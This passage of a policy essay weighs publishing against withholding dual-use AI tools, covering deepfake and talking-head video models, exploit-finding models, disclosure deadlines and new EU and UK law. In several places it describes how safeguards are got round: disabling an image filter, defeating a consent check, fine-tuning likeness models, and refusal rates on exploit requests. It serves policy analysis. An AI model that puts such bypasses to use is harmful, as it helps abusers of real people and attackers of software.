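The result for the bug finder depends heavily on how many targets receive the fix. If d falls below about 0.32, publication does more harm than good, which could easily happen with old routers that never update. Publication also does more harm than good if pD rises above about 0.68. If a laboratory has already given most defenders private access, a public release mainly helps attackers. But an average doesn't show which defenders have access. A large company may have had it for months while a volunteer has had none.

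With the likeness generator, even a perfect fix that reached everyone would prevent only 0.5L of harm, less than the 0.63L that publication adds. Publication would reduce harm overall only if attackers were almost certain to get the tool anyway (pA above 0.95).

The formula also overstates the benefit to defenders, because it counts harm as prevented even where no attacker would have had the knowledge. A more careful calculation compares the total harm in the two cases:

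- Without publication: pA·a·L·(1 − pD·s·d)
- With publication: a·L·(1 − s·d)

For the bug finder, harm falls from 0.24L to 0.19L, or by only about 0.06L before rounding, and the fix must now reach at least 54% of targets for publication to help. For the likeness generator, harm rises by 0.56L, almost as much as before. The correction therefore makes the case for publishing the bug finder much weaker but has little effect on the case against publishing the likeness generator.

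### "Someone else will publish it"

Researchers often defend a risky publication by arguing that another group would soon publish the same thing. Their argument assumes that pA in the formula is close to 1. If that is true, a researcher who stays silent gives up the credit without protecting anyone.

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) develop a more careful version of this argument. They focus on marginal risk, meaning the risk that an open-weight model adds to what people could already do with closed models or older tools. They recommend that an assessor identify the threat, describe the existing risk and defences, look for evidence of added risk, consider how easily defences could adapt, and state the assumptions. They judged six of seven earlier studies of misuse incomplete.

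They applied the method to both capabilities. They rated the marginal risk of automated vulnerability detection as low because attackers already had fuzzers, there was no evidence that criminals had used open models to find flaws, and defenders could use the same models. They found a considerable marginal risk for sexual deepfakes, because people with little skill could use open models that others had fine-tuned on a particular person. They thought it was too late to stop the spread of the general models, some of which ran on a phone, but considered it feasible to crack down on models tailored for abuse.

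The low 2024 rating for vulnerability detection was based on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Models now write working exploits, so an assessor can't simply reuse it.

Shevlane and Dafoe reject the "someone else" argument as a basis for individual decisions. They want researchers to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" Suppose that ten laboratories could each publish a dangerous method and that each has a 20% chance of doing so. From the point of view of any one laboratory, the chance that at least one of the other nine publishes is

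1 − 0.8⁹ ≈ 87%

Each of the ten could therefore conclude that holding back on its own would make little difference. If they all reason this way, they will all publish a method that would have stayed private if they had all held back.

This rule makes the most sense when only a few laboratories can do the work and they can watch one another, as with the strongest exploit-writing models. It is much less helpful to a student with a new face-swapping program that hundreds of people could write. If the student withheld it, legitimate users would lose access, and the student couldn't make the others hold back.

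Even if someone else is certain to publish, the timing matters. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) puts open-weight models 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the gap at about six months. Six months is nearly three times the 63-day average repair time, so a delay could let defenders fix many flaws before attackers get an equally good tool. A delay helps less against deepfakes, because no equivalent repair can protect the people who might appear in them.

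Companies have built similar reasoning into their safety policies. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) found that at least six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, referred explicitly or implicitly to their competitors' models when assessing marginal risk. A company might relax its safeguards if a rival released an equally capable model with weaker ones. Doing so leaves the total risk of misuse unchanged only if criminals know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. The last condition already fails for some video abuse, since people often make a picture with one model and animate it with another.

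Williams and colleagues also worry about small increases that add up. If ten releases in a row each raise the risk by 5%, the total risk rises by 63%, although each company could truthfully call its own contribution small. OpenAI tries to prevent a race to the bottom by promising in its policy to stay more protective than the other developer. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes such comparisons as "a moving target". In its example, DeepSeek and Alibaba followed a release within weeks with similarly capable open models, but without comparable evaluations.

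The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* rejects marginal-risk reasoning. It accepts that "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes a fair excuse, but not when it puts everyone's lives at risk. It also argues that normalizing this reasoning undermines cooperation, because developers should be agreeing not to build systems with unacceptable risks. This is a strong objection to using marginal risk as an industry-wide policy. It is weaker against a researcher who wants to know what one more copy of a widely available tool would do, because that is what marginal risk measures.

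Whether publishing helps defenders more than attackers can also change after release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that a model adds little risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and accessible, but that later fine-tuning can weaken its protections. It therefore recommends deciding in advance which conditions would trigger a new assessment.

### Benefits the calculation leaves out

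Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately consider only security, but they say that other benefits of publication, such as economic growth, scientific progress and international cooperation, could outweigh a loss of security. Kapoor and colleagues add that open models let more people decide how AI should behave and make it harder for a few companies to dominate the market. They acknowledge that their framework doesn't weigh such benefits against the risks either.

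This omission matters more for video than for bug finding. The formula already counts most of a bug finder's value, which is making software safer, but it leaves out a video model's value to film-makers, teachers and researchers. A result of +0.59L therefore means only that a likeness generator's other benefits would have to outweigh that harm to justify publication, not that a developer should withhold it. A general video model could pass this test more easily than a tool used mainly to put real people into pornography.

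The formula also adds up harms to different people as if they were interchangeable. A studio's savings from using an open video model don't compensate a woman whose former partner uses the same model against her. The formula omits accidents and the harms of secrecy. When a laboratory stops publishing, it is harder for outsiders to see which projects it is running and to hold it accountable for the safety of those projects.

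## What has been withheld in video generation, and did it help?

Since 2016, researchers and companies have held back code for animating faces and the weights of talking-head and voice models, and in one case withdrawn an app that was already on sale. Others usually published a rough equivalent, within days to several years. It is harder to tell how much the delays helped, because nobody can count the fakes they prevented.

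### Face2Face and the face-swap programs

The Face2Face group published its method in 2016 but kept the code private, and Hagendorff cites related papers up to 2019 whose code also stayed private. Meanwhile, in late 2017, an anonymous Reddit user began posting pornography with celebrities' faces swapped in. FakeApp appeared soon afterwards and let people who couldn't program do the same.

Withholding the Face2Face code may have prevented some fake speeches, but it could hardly have prevented the sexual deepfakes that spread from 2017 on, because the code changes a person's expression rather than swapping faces.

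Hobbyists soon published crude imitations of Face2Face. The First Order Motion Model, a much better substitute that could animate a single photograph, came out with its code and weights around the end of 2019. The Face2Face group therefore kept a lead of almost four years, compared with about six months for GPT-2. We don't know whether any propagandist wanted such a tool during those years and couldn't get one.

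In 2019 the group released FaceForensics++, a collection that includes a thousand videos altered with Face2Face and a thousand altered with each of three other methods. Researchers could request these videos to train detectors, without getting the Face2Face program.

### DeepNude

DeepNude was an app that turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude. Its makers, who gave their location as Estonia, withdrew it in June 2019 after a public outcry. They said they had launched the software several months earlier "for entertainment" and had "greatly underestimated" demand, according to *'DeepNude' app to 'undress' women shut down after furor* (2019). The downloadable version had apparently been on sale for about four days.

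The makers stopped selling the app and shut off the cloud storage from which each new installation fetched the trained model. In principle, this should have made the app useless to anyone who hadn't already installed it. But the model was only 2.1 gigabytes, and existing users had it on their own computers. The Register's *DeepNude's makers tried to deep-six their pervy AI app* (2019) describes what happened within days:

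- Hundreds of users shared cracked copies of the $50 premium version, with the trained model included.
- Programmers fixed bugs and removed the watermark that labelled the pictures as fake.
- Others decompiled the program, which partly revealed how it worked, and posted their own versions online.

Discord, a chat service, shut down a server that was promoting DeepNude, but The Register found another with more than 20,000 members. GitHub, the main site for sharing code, had removed copies of the app by 9 July. Later that year, Hagendorff noted that people could still use it through various websites.

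The makers had expected some of this. "Surely some copies of DeepNude will be shared on the web," they wrote in a statement quoted in Thalen's *GitHub bans copies of 'DeepNude' app that undresses women in photos*, adding that they didn't want to be the ones selling it. Withdrawing the app ended their profits and made copies somewhat harder and riskier to get, since some contained malware. It may have put off casual buyers, but nobody knows how many. For anyone willing to search, the app had improved, because it was now free and more stable and no longer marked its pictures as fake.

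Keeping the app private from the beginning would have worked better, though perhaps not for long. DeepNude was based on pix2pix, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley had published in 2017. Pix2pix is a general method for turning one kind of picture into another, with ordinary uses such as colouring black-and-white photographs. A programmer who had that method and enough pictures could have built a similar app without seeing DeepNude.

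### Talking heads and cloned voices

In April 2024 Microsoft presented VASA-1, which turns one portrait and a sound recording into a video of the person speaking, with natural head movements and expressions. It was fast enough for a live video call, producing up to 40 frames per second on a single high-end consumer graphics card with a starting delay of 0.17 seconds.

Microsoft published the *VASA-1* research and sample clips in which every face was computer-generated except the Mona Lisa's. The researchers wrote on the project page that they had no plans to release a demo, a product or further details of the implementation until they were "certain that the technology will be used responsibly" and in line with regulations. No developer can be certain how strangers will use a program, so this amounts to withholding it indefinitely. The researchers continued working in the area, however, and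 Microsoft later presented VASA-3D, which makes a three-dimensional talking head from one portrait and runs at up to 75 frames per second.

Similar tools were already available. ETCentric's *Microsoft's VASA-1 Can Generate Talking Faces in Real Time* mentions products from Nvidia and Runway, though it cites a judgement that VASA-1 was much more realistic. Two months after Microsoft announced VASA-1, a group led by researchers at Fudan University released Hallo, an open-weight model that also animates a portrait from a recording. Hallo was too slow for live calls, which is probably where VASA-1 would have been most useful to a fraudster. In early 2025 Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, released Ditto, an open model designed to run in real time. If Microsoft's decision prevented any live fraud, it most likely did so before Ditto's release. But the criminals who deceived Arup's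 employee in early 2024 did so without VASA-1.

Voice developers made similar choices. According to The Stack, Meta withheld the code and weights of its speech model Voicebox in 2023 until people could detect synthetic speech more easily, and worked on hidden fingerprints to aid detection. Meta's condition is better than Microsoft's because researchers can test whether detection works. However, a fingerprint in Meta's model doesn't help identify speech from other models, and that September the start-up Coqui released XTTS, a downloadable model that copied a voice from a few seconds of audio. The technology site Neowin reports that OpenAI also presented a voice-cloning model in 2024 and chose not to make it public.

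OpenAI showed its video model Sora in February 2024 but let only safety testers and selected artists use it until December. Days before Sora opened to the public, the Chinese company Tencent released the weights of HunyuanVideo, a strong general video model.

| System | What the developer withheld | From whom | For how long | Rough public equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face2Face, 2016 | Code | Everyone outside the group | Still private in 2019 | First Order Motion Model, after almost four years |
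| DeepNude, 2019 | The whole app, after selling it | New customers | No official return planned | Copies of the app, within days |
| Voicebox, 2023 | Code and weights | Everyone outside Meta | No set date | XTTS, after three months |
| Sora, 2024 | Public access and weights | All but testers and selected artists | Ten months for access, no date for weights | HunyuanVideo, after ten months |
| VASA-1, 2024 | Code, weights and demo | Everyone outside Microsoft | No set date | Hallo, after two months, and Ditto for real-time use |

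"Equivalent" is a loose term here, since the public versions differed in quality and speed. Five cases are also too few to establish a trend. The long lead in 2016 still makes sense, because few groups worked on face animation then. By 2024 many companies and universities were working on the same problems, and each could withhold only its own version.

### Limits built into products

A company can also offer a video model to the public but refuse certain uses. It might block the names and faces of real people, ask for proof of consent, or scan finished clips for nudity. These limits can work quite well when the company wants them to.

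ByteDance tightened its limits after a dispute with Hollywood. Seedance 2.0, released in February 2026, could make convincing clips of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt, and the big American studios protested that it copied actors and characters without permission. ByteDance promised stronger safeguards. In August, PlayGround.ru's *Seedance 2.5 начал блокировать создание дипфейков Круза и Питта* reported on a study in which Seedance 2.5 blocked attempts to generate such deepfakes and other studio material.

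That is good evidence that a developer can protect film stars, but much weaker evidence that it can protect other people. A filter can compare an uploaded photo with a list of famous faces, but a user's classmate or former girlfriend won't be on that list. A developer could refuse every photo of a real person, but this would also stop people from animating pictures of themselves.

Consent checks are meant to prevent deepfakes of people who haven't agreed to them. OpenAI's Sora 2 app, launched in autumn 2025, let people put their own likeness into videos after recording themselves reading numbers aloud, and let them choose who else could use that likeness. The security company Reality Defender said it got past the check within a day by impersonating well-known people. Anyone who can already make a convincing deepfake of someone can use it to fake that person's consent.

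Even a company with full control over its model may not use that control to prevent misuse. Briefly's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* reports that xAI gave Grok an image-editing feature in late December 2025, and within days people were using it to sexualise photographs of real women and girls. xAI hosted Grok itself and could have refused these requests from the start, but X didn't announce a block on undressing real people until January. In early February, Reuters journalists still got sexualised pictures from Grok, even after telling it that the people shown had not consented.

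Because xAI hosted Grok, it could stop the abuse, but the public learned of the weak safeguards only after the harm was done. ByteDance had a strong commercial reason to act quickly, because the studios could sue. The women in the Grok pictures had far less power over xAI, at least until governments got involved.

### Why these limits don't bind a downloaded model

Anyone who downloads a model can remove its filters or train it further. The first public version of the image generator Stable Diffusion came with a separate program that blanked out sexual pictures, and users could disable it by changing a few lines of code.

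*Deepfakes on Demand* reports how little the extra training takes. With low-rank adaptation, a user can fit an image model to a particular person with as few as 20 pictures, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and about 15 minutes. At that speed, one home computer could train all of the nearly 35,000 likeness models that the study counted in about a year:

35,000 × 15 minutes = 8,750 hours ≈ 365 days

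The study found most of these models on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, although Civitai already prohibited sexual images of real people. Uploaders could appear to comply by posting a model with an innocent sample picture, so the researchers looked for warning signs in the descriptions, such as the tags "sexy" and "porn". For ethical reasons, they generated no images, so their evidence concerns what uploaders advertised. The number of models grew faster after August 2024, when the company Black Forest Labs released Flux, a better open image generator. This suggests that improvements in general models made for ordinary purposes soon benefit people who make deepfakes.

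In May 2025 Civitai banned all AI models of real people, under pressure from payment companies. Like DeepNude's makers, Civitai could remove only its own copies, and within weeks users had copied thousands of the models to Hugging Face. The ban presumably still did some good, because casual users lost a convenient catalogue with search tags and sample pictures.

Old models also stay in circulation. *Deepfakes on Demand* reports that in early 2025 people were still downloading Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 2022 model, from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. ByteDance, by contrast, can switch off Seedance 2.0 once it has a stricter version.

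### The EU ban on sexual deepfake tools

Since 2 December 2026, EU law has banned tools for making sexual deepfakes, in addition to its rules on removing and labelling the results. The European Commission had not included the ban in its November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament each added a version in 2026. Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes* reports that they agreed on the law after the outrage over Grok.

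Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official text. The ban concerns realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, made without the person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. A company may not offer an AI system in the EU if either of these conditions applies:

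- The system is intended to make such material.
- People can foreseeably and repeatedly make it with the system "without requiring significant technical modification", and the company lacks adequate safeguards.

General-purpose video and image generators come under the second condition. Their developers can keep offering them if they take reasonable precautions, such as filtering the training data, refusing requests and scanning the output, and if they correct failures that people report. The precautions must match the state of the art and either prevent the abuse or make it sufficiently unlikely. Grok's image editor, as it was at the start of 2026, would have had great difficulty meeting that standard.

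The ban also applies to those who use a system to make such material. However, the AI Act generally exempts individuals who use AI for purely personal, non-professional reasons, so a man who makes a sexual deepfake of a former partner at home would probably be liable under national criminal law instead.

The ban on adult material doesn't cover cartoonish pictures, pictures of people who can't be identified, or edits that don't expose more of the body, such as brightening an existing photo. A clothes try-on app is also allowed if it doesn't reveal intimate parts.

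#### Open weights and research

A free licence doesn't exempt a model from the ban, but it is unclear how the second condition applies to open weights. The answer depends largely on whether training a low-rank adaptation, which can take 15 minutes on a home computer, counts as "significant technical modification". If it does, the developer of a general model isn't responsible for what people make after such training. If it doesn't, almost any open image or video model could be illegal, because no developer can reliably prevent such training.

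The legislators probably didn't intend the second reading. The official explanation says that what a company must do to correct misuse depends on how it distributes the system, and gives open-source releases as an example. It is also unclear whether the ban covers someone who shares a likeness model made for pornography. The purpose is clearly prohibited, but the file works only with a separate base model, so it might not count as an AI system by itself. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is accepting comments until 8 January 2027 (*EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*).

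Researchers have more freedom because the ban restricts only offering and using certain systems. The explanation says it should not stop developers from building the technical ability to generate or alter images and video, so the Face2Face group could still publish its papers. For child abuse material, the explanation allows tests of whether a system complies, where national law permits them. It doesn't mention such tests for deepfakes of adults, though a tester could ask volunteers for their consent.

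#### The first days of the ban

In *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, Mantzarlis (2026) found that nine of the ten most visited "nudifier" sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban took effect. These sites undress people in uploaded photos, and many can turn a photo into an explicit video. They received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Their main precaution was a tick box where users confirmed that the person in the photo had agreed.

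Mantzarlis tested what the sites would accept by uploading a realistic picture of a woman who doesn't exist. None of the ten sites rejected it because of its content. Eight began undressing her without payment, and six showed a nude picture for free. This doesn't prove that any site broke the law, since the picture showed no real person, but a site that relies on a tick box can't distinguish real people from invented ones. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators either inspect how the sites process photos or arrange a legal way to test the sites with real pictures that people have donated.

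At least two of the sites sent photos to a model they labelled Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba that would stay available even if the sites closed. The sites also relied on mainstream companies such as Cloudflare and Google, which regulators can reach much more easily than an anonymous operator. The European Commission has started with mainstream companies, asking Google, Apple and Meta what they do to keep nudifiers out of their app stores, search results and social networks.

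Offering a banned tool can lead to a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. These fines are more likely to worry a large AI company than a small site that can move to a new address. National authorities also have to be ready to impose them. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament complained in November that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that only one of the ten sites, which was governed by Estonian law, appeared to have gone offline by the first afternoon. Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green member of the Parliament whom deepfakes have targeted, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". It is too soon to judge the ban after a few days, though, and visits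 to the sites over the coming months will be a better measure.

### Britain and the United States

British law has focused on people who make or share sexual deepfakes without consent. The Online Safety Act made sharing them a crime, but *Deepfakes on Demand* notes that critics objected because making them was still legal. A later law made it a crime in England and Wales, from early 2026, to create such an image of an adult or to ask someone else to create it. In December 2025 the government also announced plans to ban nudification tools.

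| | Making a sexual deepfake of an adult | Sharing it | Offering the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Mostly a matter for national criminal law | Member states must make it a crime by June 2027 | Banned since December 2026 |
| England and Wales | A crime since early 2026 | A crime since 2024 | Ban announced in December 2025 |
| United States, federal law | No general criminal ban | A crime since May 2025 | No general ban |

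The British approach covers people who use a downloaded model, whom the EU's ban on tools probably misses. But the police need to know that a picture exists and who made it, which is difficult if the maker never shares it. A ban on tools can make abuse less convenient for thousands of people at once, mainly those who couldn't or wouldn't set up a model themselves.

The US Take It Down Act doesn't prohibit nudifier tools, and officials have sometimes used older laws against them. In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 popular nudifier sites under California's unfair competition law, and several of the sites later went offline or blocked visitors from California.

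## What has been withheld in vulnerability finding, and did it help?

People who find software vulnerabilities usually keep them secret for a fixed number of days, whereas Microsoft set no date for releasing its talking-head model VASA-1. Security researchers settled on fixed deadlines after years of argument. In 2026 AI companies also began withholding the models that find vulnerabilities, so that defenders could use them first.

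### How disclosure got its deadlines

In the early 1990s, someone who found a flaw usually told the software's maker and waited. Some makers took years to respond, since their customers didn't know anything needed fixing. In 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a public mailing list where researchers posted the details of flaws, often with a working exploit. Supporters of this "full disclosure" argued that criminals might already know about a flaw and that many companies acted only when publicity forced them to. Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, called the practice "information anarchy" in a 2001 essay. He blamed it for helping people write worms such as Code Red, which had infected hundreds of thousands of computers that summer.

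Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the finder keeps a flaw secret only until a deadline. The CERT Coordination Center, which passes reports between finders and software makers, adopted a 45-day limit in 2000. Project Zero, Google's flaw-finding team, chose 90 days in 2014. The following January it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's planned patch, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Google then added a 14-day grace period for patches that are nearly ready. If criminals are already exploiting a flaw, Google allows only seven days, because secrecy then mainly keeps the victims uninformed.

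A 90-day deadline has become the convention, and Anthropic follows it. There is some evidence that such pressure works. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues found in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010) that once a flaw became public, the vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. But a deadline can't do much to hurry a volunteer who already has more reports than they have time to handle.

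AI makes it harder to choose the right deadline. Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone else finds a particular flaw within a year, the top of the range that Herr, Schneier and Morris estimated in 2017. If the risk stays constant through the year, the chance within 90 days is

1 − 0.8^(90/365) ≈ 5%

If AI tools raised the yearly chance to 60%, the 90-day chance would be about 20%, which is a reason to shorten the deadline. But overloaded maintainers need more time to write patches, and careful checking delays the report to the maintainer. In May, Anthropic had 827 confirmed severe flaws that it had not yet reported.

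### Proving that a secret flaw exists

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model had found thousands of severe vulnerabilities, but Anthropic couldn't describe most of its evidence without helping attackers. For many of the unpatched flaws, it instead published a cryptographic hash, the same kind of fingerprint that provenance records use, and promised to reveal the details after a fix.

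The method works like a sealed envelope. The finder writes a report m, adds a long random string r, and publishes only the fingerprint

h = H(r‖m)

H is a public hash function and ‖ means joining the two texts. After the patch, the finder publishes r and m, and anyone can recompute h to confirm that the report hasn't changed.

The random string keeps an attacker from guessing the report. A short report might name only a function and a type of flaw. With a million functions and 50 common types, there are 50 million possible reports, and an ordinary computer could try them all in minutes. If the report also includes a secret random string, the attacker would have to guess that too, which isn't feasible.

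A fingerprint proves only that the finder had the text by a certain date, not that the flaw is real or that nobody else knows about it. A dishonest company could publish fingerprints of several hundred guesses and later reveal only the correct ones, so it matters how many of the texts it eventually reveals.

Outsiders can check a patched flaw much sooner. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the programmer Willison (2026) looked up the OpenBSD flaw Anthropic had described. He found a patch dated 25 March, 13 days before the announcement, and the code around it was indeed 27 years old.

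### Two weaknesses in old encryption keys

Sometimes a flaw is in a system that has no maker to warn privately. In early November 2026, Google DeepMind announced two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA, an old system for encrypting and signing data. Its AI agents had found them within weeks, with guidance from human experts. According to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (November 2026), one weakness gets around older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring 1024-bit keys in bulk.

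An RSA key contains a public number N, which is the product of two secret prime numbers:

N = p·q

Anyone who can factor N into p and q can work out the private key. In a 1024-bit key, N has about 309 digits, and factoring it takes an enormous amount of computing. Attacking many keys together can take less computing per key if part of the work is reusable. If the shared work takes S units of computing and each key then takes a further c, attacking n keys takes S/n + c units per key. An attack that requires far too much computing for one key might therefore be worthwhile against a million.

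The remedy, which has long been available, is to switch to longer keys or a different system. The American standards agency NIST told federal agencies to stop signing with 1024-bit keys after 2013. But each owner has to make the change, and many old devices and some email systems still use the short keys. Nobody has a list of those owners, so a 90-day private warning couldn't have reached them. A public announcement can at least persuade some of them to switch, and it doesn't need to include full instructions for the attack.

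### Project Glasswing

Anthropic gave defenders access to Mythos Preview first, much as someone who finds a single flaw tells defenders first. It announced on 7 April that it didn't plan to release the model generally. It set up Project Glasswing with 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations.

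In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. The company expected many competitors to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access.

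A week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, to Glasswing members. It has kept this arrangement for later versions. In October it merged Glasswing into a larger programme with three levels of access. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that Anthropic's public models block most cyber work, some of it legitimate, and that vetted users can apply to have fewer requests blocked.

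### OpenAI's Critical threshold and Daybreak

OpenAI has a written rule for deciding when a model is dangerous enough to need the strictest protection. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions, set out in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026):

- Without human help, it can find zero-days of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them.
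- Given only a broad goal, it can devise a new kind of attack on a well-protected target and carry it out from start to finish.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level of capability in Astra, a general model it was preparing to release. The company had only a few days of preliminary results, but its rule doesn't require proof that a model has reached that level. Before any customer could use Astra, OpenAI paused internal work with the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements, added protection for its weights, and began monitoring its actions and written reasoning, even during training.

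Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reports that OpenAI delayed Astra's release. The delay was short, and by 10 September the company was broadly releasing a version that could do defensive work. However, Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not give every user the same cyber capabilities.

Three days after its warning about Astra, OpenAI divided Daybreak, its programme for defenders, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the filters that screen a user's requests before a general model answers. The model itself may still refuse, because OpenAI has trained it to. Daybreak Red therefore offers models with extra security training that refuse less often. OpenAI measured the difference with requests for advanced work, such as getting around a login or combining several flaws into one attack:

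| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

For the riskiest requests, then, removing the filters made almost no difference, and nearly all of the protection came from the model's training.

GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on 5 November, has the tightest limits. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI rates it Critical, up from High for its predecessor. OpenAI first gave access to a few approved Daybreak Red customers. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* that OpenAI planned to extend access to the rest of the Red tier over the following weeks.

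### Google's Fairwind Program

Google started its own programme for governments and other trusted partners on 2 September (Flynn, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, 2026). Members could at first use the small model Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber and CodeMender, which helps find and repair flaws (GadgetBond, *What is Google's Fairwind Program?*, 2026).

Google soon added its strongest models. At the beginning of October, selected members received Gemini 4 Argon without its cyber guardrails. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Google's statement that Argon had found a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals use worldwide. Everyone else got Argon on 13 October. Gemini 4 Carbon followed on 28 October, again to selected defenders first. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (KIberblick, 2026) reports that Google said developers,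 companies and consumers would get it "as soon as possible" but gave no date.

### How the companies check users

| Programme | Work it is meant for | Who can join |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Watching for break-ins, responding to them, analysing malware | Organisations and individual researchers |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Penetration testing and simulated attacks | Organisations only |
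| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Securing the most critical software, with the fewest blocked requests | Existing Glasswing members moved here |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Finding flaws, reviewing code, responding to incidents, testing patches | Approved individuals and organisations |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced vulnerability research, exploit testing, simulated attacks | Approved individuals and organisations, with further approval for GPT-6 Cyber |
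| Google, Fairwind | Internal security, incident response and penetration testing | Governments, infrastructure operators and large technology platforms |

Each company checks who applicants are and then monitors their accounts. Google runs a background check, logs use and forbids members from sharing access. OpenAI verifies identities and requires legal statements about how people will use the models. Anthropic requires users to let it retain their data, and LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the arrangement as closer surveillance in exchange for fewer filters.

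The companies also have login rules, because a criminal could still steal an approved account. Since September OpenAI has required individual Daybreak members to use a hardware security key, a small device that responds only to the genuine website, so a fake login page can't capture anything useful. *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum, reports that Defense Access users must adopt similar protection by 15 December. They must also stop using API keys, which are long passwords that programs use and that work for anyone who copies them. TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026) reports that organisations using GPT-6 Cyber must log in through a central system with a second check.

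These checks can confirm that someone works for a bank's security team, but not that they will test only the bank's computers, so the companies also keep logs.

### What defenders did with the time

Glasswing members found flaws quickly, and some also fixed them quickly. By October the project had helped uncover more than 100,000 vulnerabilities, according to Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026). By May, a single release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. In the autumn, Mozilla began fixing the 81 severe Firefox flaws that GPT-6 Cyber had found soon after OpenAI reported them.

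Mosk's study is still the best evidence that early access made people safer. In it, attackers exploited a smaller share of the early-access group's flaws. But that group was 13 large organisations, and most open-source maintainers had much less help.

In October, Anthropic (2026) wrote that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk" because verifying and fixing flaws is harder than finding them. It started offering open-source projects regular free scans and sending engineers to help protect power grids, water systems and transport networks.

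### How much time did withholding buy?

Whether withholding helped depends on what ended the defenders' head start. Anthropic publicly released Fable 5 63 days after it announced Glasswing, though many partners had already used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement. With Gemini 4 Argon, defenders had less than two weeks before the public release.

Two months is too short for most repairs to reach users. For a flaw found on the day of the announcement, Anthropic's average of two weeks to write a patch, plus the three months that Moody's found organisations typically take to install one, comes to

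14 days + 91 days = 105 days

That would have left many users exposed until late July, six weeks after Fable 5 came out. Many partners and maintainers also found or learned of the flaws in their software much later than April.

However, the public release didn't give attackers everything that defenders had, because Fable 5 came with safeguards. Later public models such as Claude Opus 5.5 have them too. If these safeguards work, defenders keep their head start as long as criminals have no equally capable model without safeguards.

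Competitors caught up sooner than the 6 to 12 months Anthropic had forecast. In June, less than three months after the Glasswing announcement, an updated GPT-5.5-Cyber beat Mythos 5 on a vulnerability benchmark, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. A benchmark is a narrow comparison, but this result suggests that Anthropic alone could not have kept this capability scarce for long. CyberMaterial reports that OpenAI also restricted its model, initially to about 30 partners, so attackers gained little from the competition.

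Defenders would permanently lose their head start once an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview. If open models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months, that would happen between October 2026 and April 2027. Withholding the model probably gave defenders at least two months and perhaps as much as a year. Only the longer end of that range gives slow users time to install patches.

### Bypasses and stolen accounts

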